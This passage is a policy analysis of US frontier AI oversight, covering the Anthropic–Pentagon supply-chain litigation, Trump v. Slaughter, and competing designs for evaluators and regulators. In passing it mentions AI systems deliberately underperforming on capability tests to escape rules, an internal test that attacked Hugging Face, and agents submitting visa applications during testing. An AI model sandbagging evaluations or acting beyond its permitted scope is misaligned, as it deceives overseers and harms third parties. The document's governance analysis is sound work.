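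Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a defence secretary could exclude any developer if he had reasonable grounds to see a security risk.

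On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling put companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough to rehear (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts unless Anthropic wins, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider sanctions.

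### What separates regulation from personal rule

An official who regulates under law can act only for certain reasons, must state them, and must answer to someone who can overrule him. The Anthropic case tested each of these protections.

Narrow legal grounds limit what an official can punish. Anthropic won in California partly because of the phrase "an adversary" and lost in Washington partly because of the phrase "any person". A law might let an official block a model only if the model gave criminals substantial new help in killing large numbers of people. The official could not lawfully use that power against a company that had criticised the president unless the company's model met that test.

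Written reasons let outsiders compare an official's explanation with his conduct. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered one. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The government first claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, but later cited the danger of a corrupted update instead. Without a written record, the court would have had much less evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The Commerce Department left its June restriction largely unexplained, so outsiders could not compare its reasons with its conduct.

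Court review is slower and weaker when an official invokes national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It described Anthropic's possible loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and was reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that in September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to take steps that the law required before an exclusion as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From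 DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Section 3252 contains a clause that could keep some decisions out of court when the government restricts what it discloses about them, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around it.

None of the powers that the government used or threatened to use came from a law on frontier AI. Congress passed the two supply chain laws in 2010 and 2018, and the Defense Production Act in 1950. Even without AI regulation, the president could intervene in Anthropic's decisions by using broad laws written for other purposes, and the courts had to work out the limits of those laws afterwards. A narrow AI law would not repeal those powers, but Congress could use one to restrict how officials apply them to developers.

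### An independent AI agency after Trump v. Slaughter

A regulator is also a poor check on a president who can dismiss her for disagreeing with him. For decades, Congress dealt with this by creating independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

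On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law protecting Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from being fired at will by the president was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and enforces the law against them. He reasoned that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to fire the people who use them. The ruling overturned what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners.

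An AI agency that could fine developers or block releases would almost certainly exercise executive power too. Congress could still give it five commissioners with long terms, but they would serve only as long as the president wanted. Suppose three of the five intended to block a model made by one of his donors. He could dismiss one before the vote, and the tie would leave the agency without a majority to stop the release.

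Roberts defended this arrangement on democratic grounds. An official whom the president can't remove doesn't answer to the voters through him, and she may become more dependent on Congress instead. Anyone who objects to chief executives because nobody elected them has the same problem with independent commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the majority had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). For frontier AI, the choice is between a regulator who answers to voters through a president with his own uses for the models, and one who is freer to oppose him but answers to voters less directly.

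The court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted 5–4 to keep in place an order that prevents Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. But the possible exception rests partly on the history of the early national banks, and an AI agency has no comparable history.

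The ruling may also affect the technical staff. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service rules that protect many federal workers from political dismissal, although other precedents still protect them. Evaluators who expected to be fired for an unwelcome result would be less likely to report one.

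*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns federal officials, so Trump still can't dismiss California's Attorney General or a European commissioner. The court also accepted that the rule might not apply to a body with no executive power. A federal institute that only tested models and published the results might be exempt, but it could not block a release. Congress would therefore struggle to create a federal agency that could block a release and was also independent of the president.

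A company faces no such constitutional barrier. It could adopt Caputo's proposal and stop its chief executive from dismissing safety staff at will. Its safety officers would then be harder to fire than the head of a federal AI agency.

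## How an outside overseer could be designed

Most proposals for an outside overseer start with a safety test run by someone other than the developer. They differ on whether the overseer would block the release of a model that fails, advise against it or only publish the result. They also differ on whether the overseer would be a government agency, an industry-funded body or a private company with a government licence.

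Frontier developers or their leaders published three of the most detailed proposals in June and July 2026. Each proposal would restrict the company behind it, but would also limit the overseer in ways that the company might find convenient.

### An agency that can block a release

Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a dangerous release or reverse one already made. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

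Anthropic (2026) filled in the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Every large developer would have to engage at least one outside evaluator, who would examine its models and publish a review of its risk report. A government agency could step in if:

- the company had not completed or published the required work;
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
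- the company or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could fine the company or forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with several possible limits on them. One limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with full access had judged a model safe, the agency could do nothing, even if its own staff thought the model was dangerous. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would make the evaluator's judgement decisive, and the developer would normally have hired the evaluator. Another limit would make the agency ask a court for each remedy.

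### An agency that can only advise

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding and access to classified computers. Once it had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

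Publicity and the courts would put some pressure on the developer. If a company released a model after CAISI had reported that it failed a cyber test, a victim of a later attack could use the report to show that the company knew about the danger. Advice could therefore have more force than it seems to. It would least affect a company that expected to go bankrupt unless it released the model.

OpenAI argues that CAISI should take on new duties gradually, as it gains staff and expertise. This is sensible for an agency with about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But the argument only supports postponing a veto, and OpenAI's blueprint does not include one at any stage.

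### An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. He was running Google DeepMind when he published the plan in July. He gave up that role in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

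The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

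Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Its members fund it through fees based partly on their revenue and the number of brokers they employ. To adopt a new rule, FINRA sends a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

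A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the judges thought a private body probably could not legally use that much power without a government agency checking it first. A private AI body that blocked a release could face the same challenge, so Congress would probably have to give developers a quick appeal to a federal agency.

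FINRA has been of some use despite its industry funding, but it has missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his multibillion-dollar scheme collapsed. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

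### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA has thousands of members, but a similar body for frontier AI might have about a dozen. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a body cost $600 million a year to run. If 3,000 firms shared the cost equally, each would pay $200,000, and losing one would make little difference. If a dozen developers paid in proportion to their revenue, and the largest earned a third of their combined revenue, that company would pay $200 million and could put a third of the budget at risk by threatening to leave. A law could make membership compulsory, as it is for brokers, but the company could still lobby for lower fees.

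Expulsion would also be a less believable threat. When FINRA expels a broker, the customers can easily move to another. Suspending OpenAI would cut off hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, and OpenAI would know that any regulator would be reluctant to do that. FINRA can also fill a disciplinary panel with people from firms that have no stake in the case. That would be harder with a dozen AI companies, because nearly all of them compete with, supply or invest in the accused.

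The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) explains that FINRA must have more public governors than industry ones, to limit the industry's influence. The paper, two of whose three authors held senior AI posts in government, warns that the public governors may develop conflicts of interest of their own. It also points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

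A coordinated slowdown would need government backing too, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

### What became of the White House's plan

In July 2026 the White House was considering something close to Hassabis's proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk had praised Hassabis's version. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the work then stalled.

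By September, Musk was among those opposing the plan. He, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to President Trump separately, and Trump did not approve the plan. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, says the three men were worried about who would be chosen for the body and about concentrating power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

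All three men had business reasons to object. Meta and xAI compete with those companies, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. But their worry was reasonable, because a body dominated by three developers could write tests that favored the developers' own models. Giving public governors a majority would be a better remedy than not creating the body.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could not bind Meta or xAI without a law giving it that power. Two weeks later, all five leading developers signed an accord that relied instead on each company's own controls and auditor.

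The idea remained a possibility after the accord. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, might let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton has experience of supervising FINRA because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. His task force had 120 days to report to Trump, which made the report due around the beginning of February 2027. The task force was also considering whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

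As of early December, the administration had agreed on dates for the accord but had not created a FINRA-style body. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed another role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking models, and could pay higher salaries than a government agency could. The government would withdraw the licence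 of any regulator that failed to achieve the result.

Competition could also push regulators to be lenient, because developers are their customers. The government is supposed to prevent this by watching the results, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work well. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lax one have a 1% chance. The chances of ten years without a catastrophe are:

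strict: 0.999^10 ≈ 99%

lax: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

A lax regulator would very probably have a perfect record after a decade. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' work directly, for example by giving them a model with a known flaw and seeing which ones found it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November he presented recommendations for further measures, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations. Under these, the state would set minimum standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency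 shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

If California writes the standards itself, its verifiers will compete over how to check models but not over how safe a model must be, so they can't attract clients by setting looser standards. The legislature has not yet made the recommendations law.

Supporters of private checking disagree about how much power the government should keep. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let private bodies take over the checking gradually, with government approval, and the government would always keep the power to act if they failed.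 ARI has the better argument where a mistake could be catastrophic, because withdrawing a verifier's licence does not stop a dangerous model that the verifier has already approved.

### An international inspectorate

None of these bodies could inspect a developer in China. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposed authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model.

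An AI authority modeled on the atomic agency might have limited power. When a country breaks its nuclear commitments, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's response. An AI authority with the same powers could not stop a release in either country unless that country's government agreed. Inspection would also be harder, because people can copy a model's weights but not uranium.

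An inspectorate could help even without the power to punish. Two governments could make and keep more ambitious promises if they both trusted the inspectors' reports.

Hassabis hopes that an American body would be the first step towards shared international standards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably not accept the judgement of an American body funded by American companies. The National reported in December that Britain wanted to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI.

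### A failed test on day 25

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 30-day review and plans to release it on day 31. On day 25, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts, above the limit of one. By then, about 2,000 of the company's engineers have been using the model in their work for two months.

| Design | Who learns of the failure | Who can stop the release | Who can stop the internal use | Appeal |
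|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Evaluator and developer, then the agency and the public through the published review | The agency, or a court at its request | The agency or a court, in extreme cases | Fast court review |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The body, the developer and any federal agency involved in the test | The developer | The developer | Nothing to appeal |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same | The body, for the US market | The developer | Not specified; under FINRA's system, the SEC and then a court |
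| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and the developer, then the public | The developer | The developer | Nothing to appeal |
| Regulatory market | The private regulator and the developer | The regulator, if the law gives it that power | The same | Depends on the licensing law |
| California's recommendations | The verifier and the developer, then probably the state | The state, in an emergency | The state, in an emergency | Probably the state courts |
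| International authority | Inspectors, then governments | The developer's own government | The developer's own government | Depends on the treaty |

The developer would probably reply that customers will get a different product from the one that failed. A filter that blocks requests to attack a network may make the released version safe even though the underlying model is dangerous. Someone would then have to test the filter in the remaining five days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals both take safeguards into account, so neither would treat the failed test as decisive.

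Anthropic's framework requires regular outside evaluation but sets no fixed review period before each release, so the evaluator's published review might appear only after the model was on sale. The agency's fourth ground for acting concerns models "as deployed", and the agency could use it before release only if the 2,000 engineers' work counted as deployment. Congress could fix this timing problem by requiring the evaluator to report a serious failure to the agency immediately.

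During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could release the model on day 26. It might hesitate, because the government has other powers, such as sending another export-control letter like the one Anthropic received from the Commerce Department in June. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly says that the review set up by Trump's June order may prove close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny. A developer might prefer a formal veto, with published grounds and a right of appeal, to an informal one without either.

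Under Hassabis's and OpenAI's proposals, the engineers could keep using the model on day 26 whatever happened to the release.

### Which companies and uses to cover

Anthropic's proposal would apply to companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hassabis's proposal would instead apply to any organisation whose model scored above a threshold on a set of capability tests, wherever the organisation was based and whether or not it published the model's weights.

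The fullest duties under the three state laws depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a start-up with no revenue and a $2 billion research budget. Anthropic's rule would apply to that start-up if its models were large enough. Neither those duties nor Anthropic's rule would apply to a company that used 10^24 operations to copy a leading model's abilities into a much smaller one. Hassabis's rule would, if the small model did well enough on the tests.

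With a computing threshold, a developer knows before training whether the rules will apply. Under a capability threshold, it might find out only afterwards, and it could be tempted to make a model do badly in tests on purpose. A legislature could use both, with the computing threshold as the normal rule and a power to add any model below it that performed like a frontier model.

Internal use of models is harder to regulate. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). OpenAI would require incident reports only for "deployed models", which might leave out both events. Anthropic's definition of a critical incident closely follows California's and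 would also exclude most accidents of this kind.

OpenAI proposes that assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine highly capable internal deployments. The risk reports Anthropic proposes would cover a company's internal models if they were substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Either measure would give officials more information than they have now. But a report every six months could come four months after a dangerous test had begun.

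An overseer could require a developer to notify it when certain triggers are met, such as giving a model to more than 1,000 employees or letting it run for days with internet access. The developer could then continue unless the overseer objected. Reviewing every internal version before anyone used it would be too slow, because a developer might produce 200 versions in a year and a 30-day wait for each would stop most research. Even the triggers would slow some research, and companies would try to stay just below them.

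### Who chooses and pays the tester

A Council on Foreign Relations paper compares a developer that pays its own evaluator to a bank that paid for its own credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to securities that later collapsed, and the companies selling those securities paid the agencies.

Developers that choose their own evaluators can pick lenient ones, a problem Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Suppose three evaluators have a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. A developer that wanted an easy review would hire the third. If an agency instead assigned one of the three at random, the average chance would be 70%, and the third evaluator would no longer win extra business by being lenient.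 Random assignment works only if every evaluator on the list is competent, and few organisations can yet test for both biological and cyber risks.

Even an evaluator that the developer did not choose may depend on the industry's money. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common fund that all developers pay into, so that no single company's payment matters much. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further and separate the writing of standards from the testing. The people who decide what counts as safe would receive no money from AI companies, which could pay for shared testing equipment instead.

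This separation would cost taxpayers something, but writing standards is far cheaper than running large tests. It would protect the setting of standards, which matters most because a lenient standard affects every model, whereas a lenient evaluator affects only the models that evaluator tests.

### What the tester can see

Developers now voluntarily let outsiders test their models, usually under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A company that disliked an evaluator's last report could refuse that evaluator access to its next model.

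Anthropic would give evaluators a legal right to see the company's most capable models and the unredacted versions of its risk report and system cards (documents describing a model's tests and their results). Evaluators would also be entitled to reasonable answers to their questions. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company treated them.

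The right to question staff matters as much as access to the model. In the invented case, an evaluator with access only to the model would know that the model had broken into the network six times, but an engineer might also know that an earlier version had done the same two months before and that managers had still approved it for internal use. An overseer that spoke only to people the company selected could miss this, much as the FAA missed what some Boeing employees knew.

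More access also means more people who could leak or steal a model. If five evaluators each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 5%. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to meet security standards that match the sensitivity of what they can see. It would be safest for evaluators to work on the developer's computers, but the company could then watch their tests and learn the questions before the next one. Using government computers would avoid that, though few agencies have enough to run frontier models.

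### Missed deadlines and emergencies

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the overseer misses it. OpenAI would let the developer go ahead. Under American law, FINRA's proposed rules can similarly take effect if the SEC doesn't act in time. New drugs, by contrast, stay off the market even if the Food and Drug Administration misses its deadline.

If a missed deadline means approval, a developer benefits from delaying the review. It could answer the agency's questions slowly, or submit a model when the agency is busy with others. Congress could also weaken the system without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's budget. If the model has to wait for a decision instead, the agency has less reason to hurry, and a developer could lose months of sales because of a staff shortage.

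Under OpenAI's rule, a developer that released a model after a missed deadline might still lose government customers, because OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban unevaluated frontier systems from their computers. That risk would matter much less to a company that sold mainly to consumers.

A better rule would depend on what the tests had found so far. If there was no sign of danger by day 30, the developer could go ahead. If the model had failed a serious test, for example on day 25, the overseer could have ten more days to check the safeguards. With the earlier figures for a model's value and the cost of a catastrophe, this delay would cost about $1.1 billion and would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 9,000. The clock should also stop whenever the developer is late with information.

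Some dangers appear after release or during internal use. California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown. Anthropic suggests letting an agency impose a temporary restriction when a catastrophe is imminent. The restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were seven days, for example, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its June order to a judge by then.

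A short limit would also make the power less useful to a president who wanted to punish a company. But a judge with a week to decide would rely heavily on the government's technical account, especially if the evidence was classified. The overseer would have to act before an open model is released, because nobody can recall it afterward.

### Whistleblowers

An overseer that visits a few times a year will miss things that employees see every day. Anthropic's proposal would require anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors to report concerns, and would protect anyone who reported a concern to the agency in good faith. OpenAI's proposal would also protect employees who go to regulators. Hassabis's essay doesn't mention whistleblowers.

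California's SB 53 might not protect an engineer who told a private overseer, such as an industry-funded standards body, about the hidden test results. A law creating such an overseer should therefore name it as a recipient of protected disclosures. The law should also cover contractors, who do much of the testing and are easier to dismiss than employees.

Wider protection will produce more false alarms. If 100 employees report concerns and only five of the reports are serious, investigators will spend most of their time on the other 95. Some employees might also file safety complaints to avoid being dismissed for poor work. The overseer can limit the harm to innocent companies by keeping reports confidential until it has checked them.

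### Lawsuits and insurance as a backstop

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a developer that passed the review can still be sued. Protection from lawsuits would give companies a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage.

The shield would also remove a reason to do more than the tests required. Suppose a developer discovers a danger that no test covers, and fixing it would cost $50 million. If victims could sue for $2 billion and the chance of an accident was 5%, the company would expect to lose $100 million by ignoring the danger, so it would pay for the fix. With a complete shield, it would save $50 million by doing nothing. Anthropic accordingly opposes immunity for companies that comply with a federal law, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection.

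Compulsory insurance could cover developers that are too small to pay a large claim. If each had to buy $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $20 million a year for a company with a 0.2% annual chance of causing a loss that large, and $100 million for one with a 1% chance. The riskier company could save $80 million a year by becoming as safe as the other. Insurers would need good estimates of those chances, and an overseer's test results would be one of the few sources. But cover of that size would do very little for the victims of a catastrophe.
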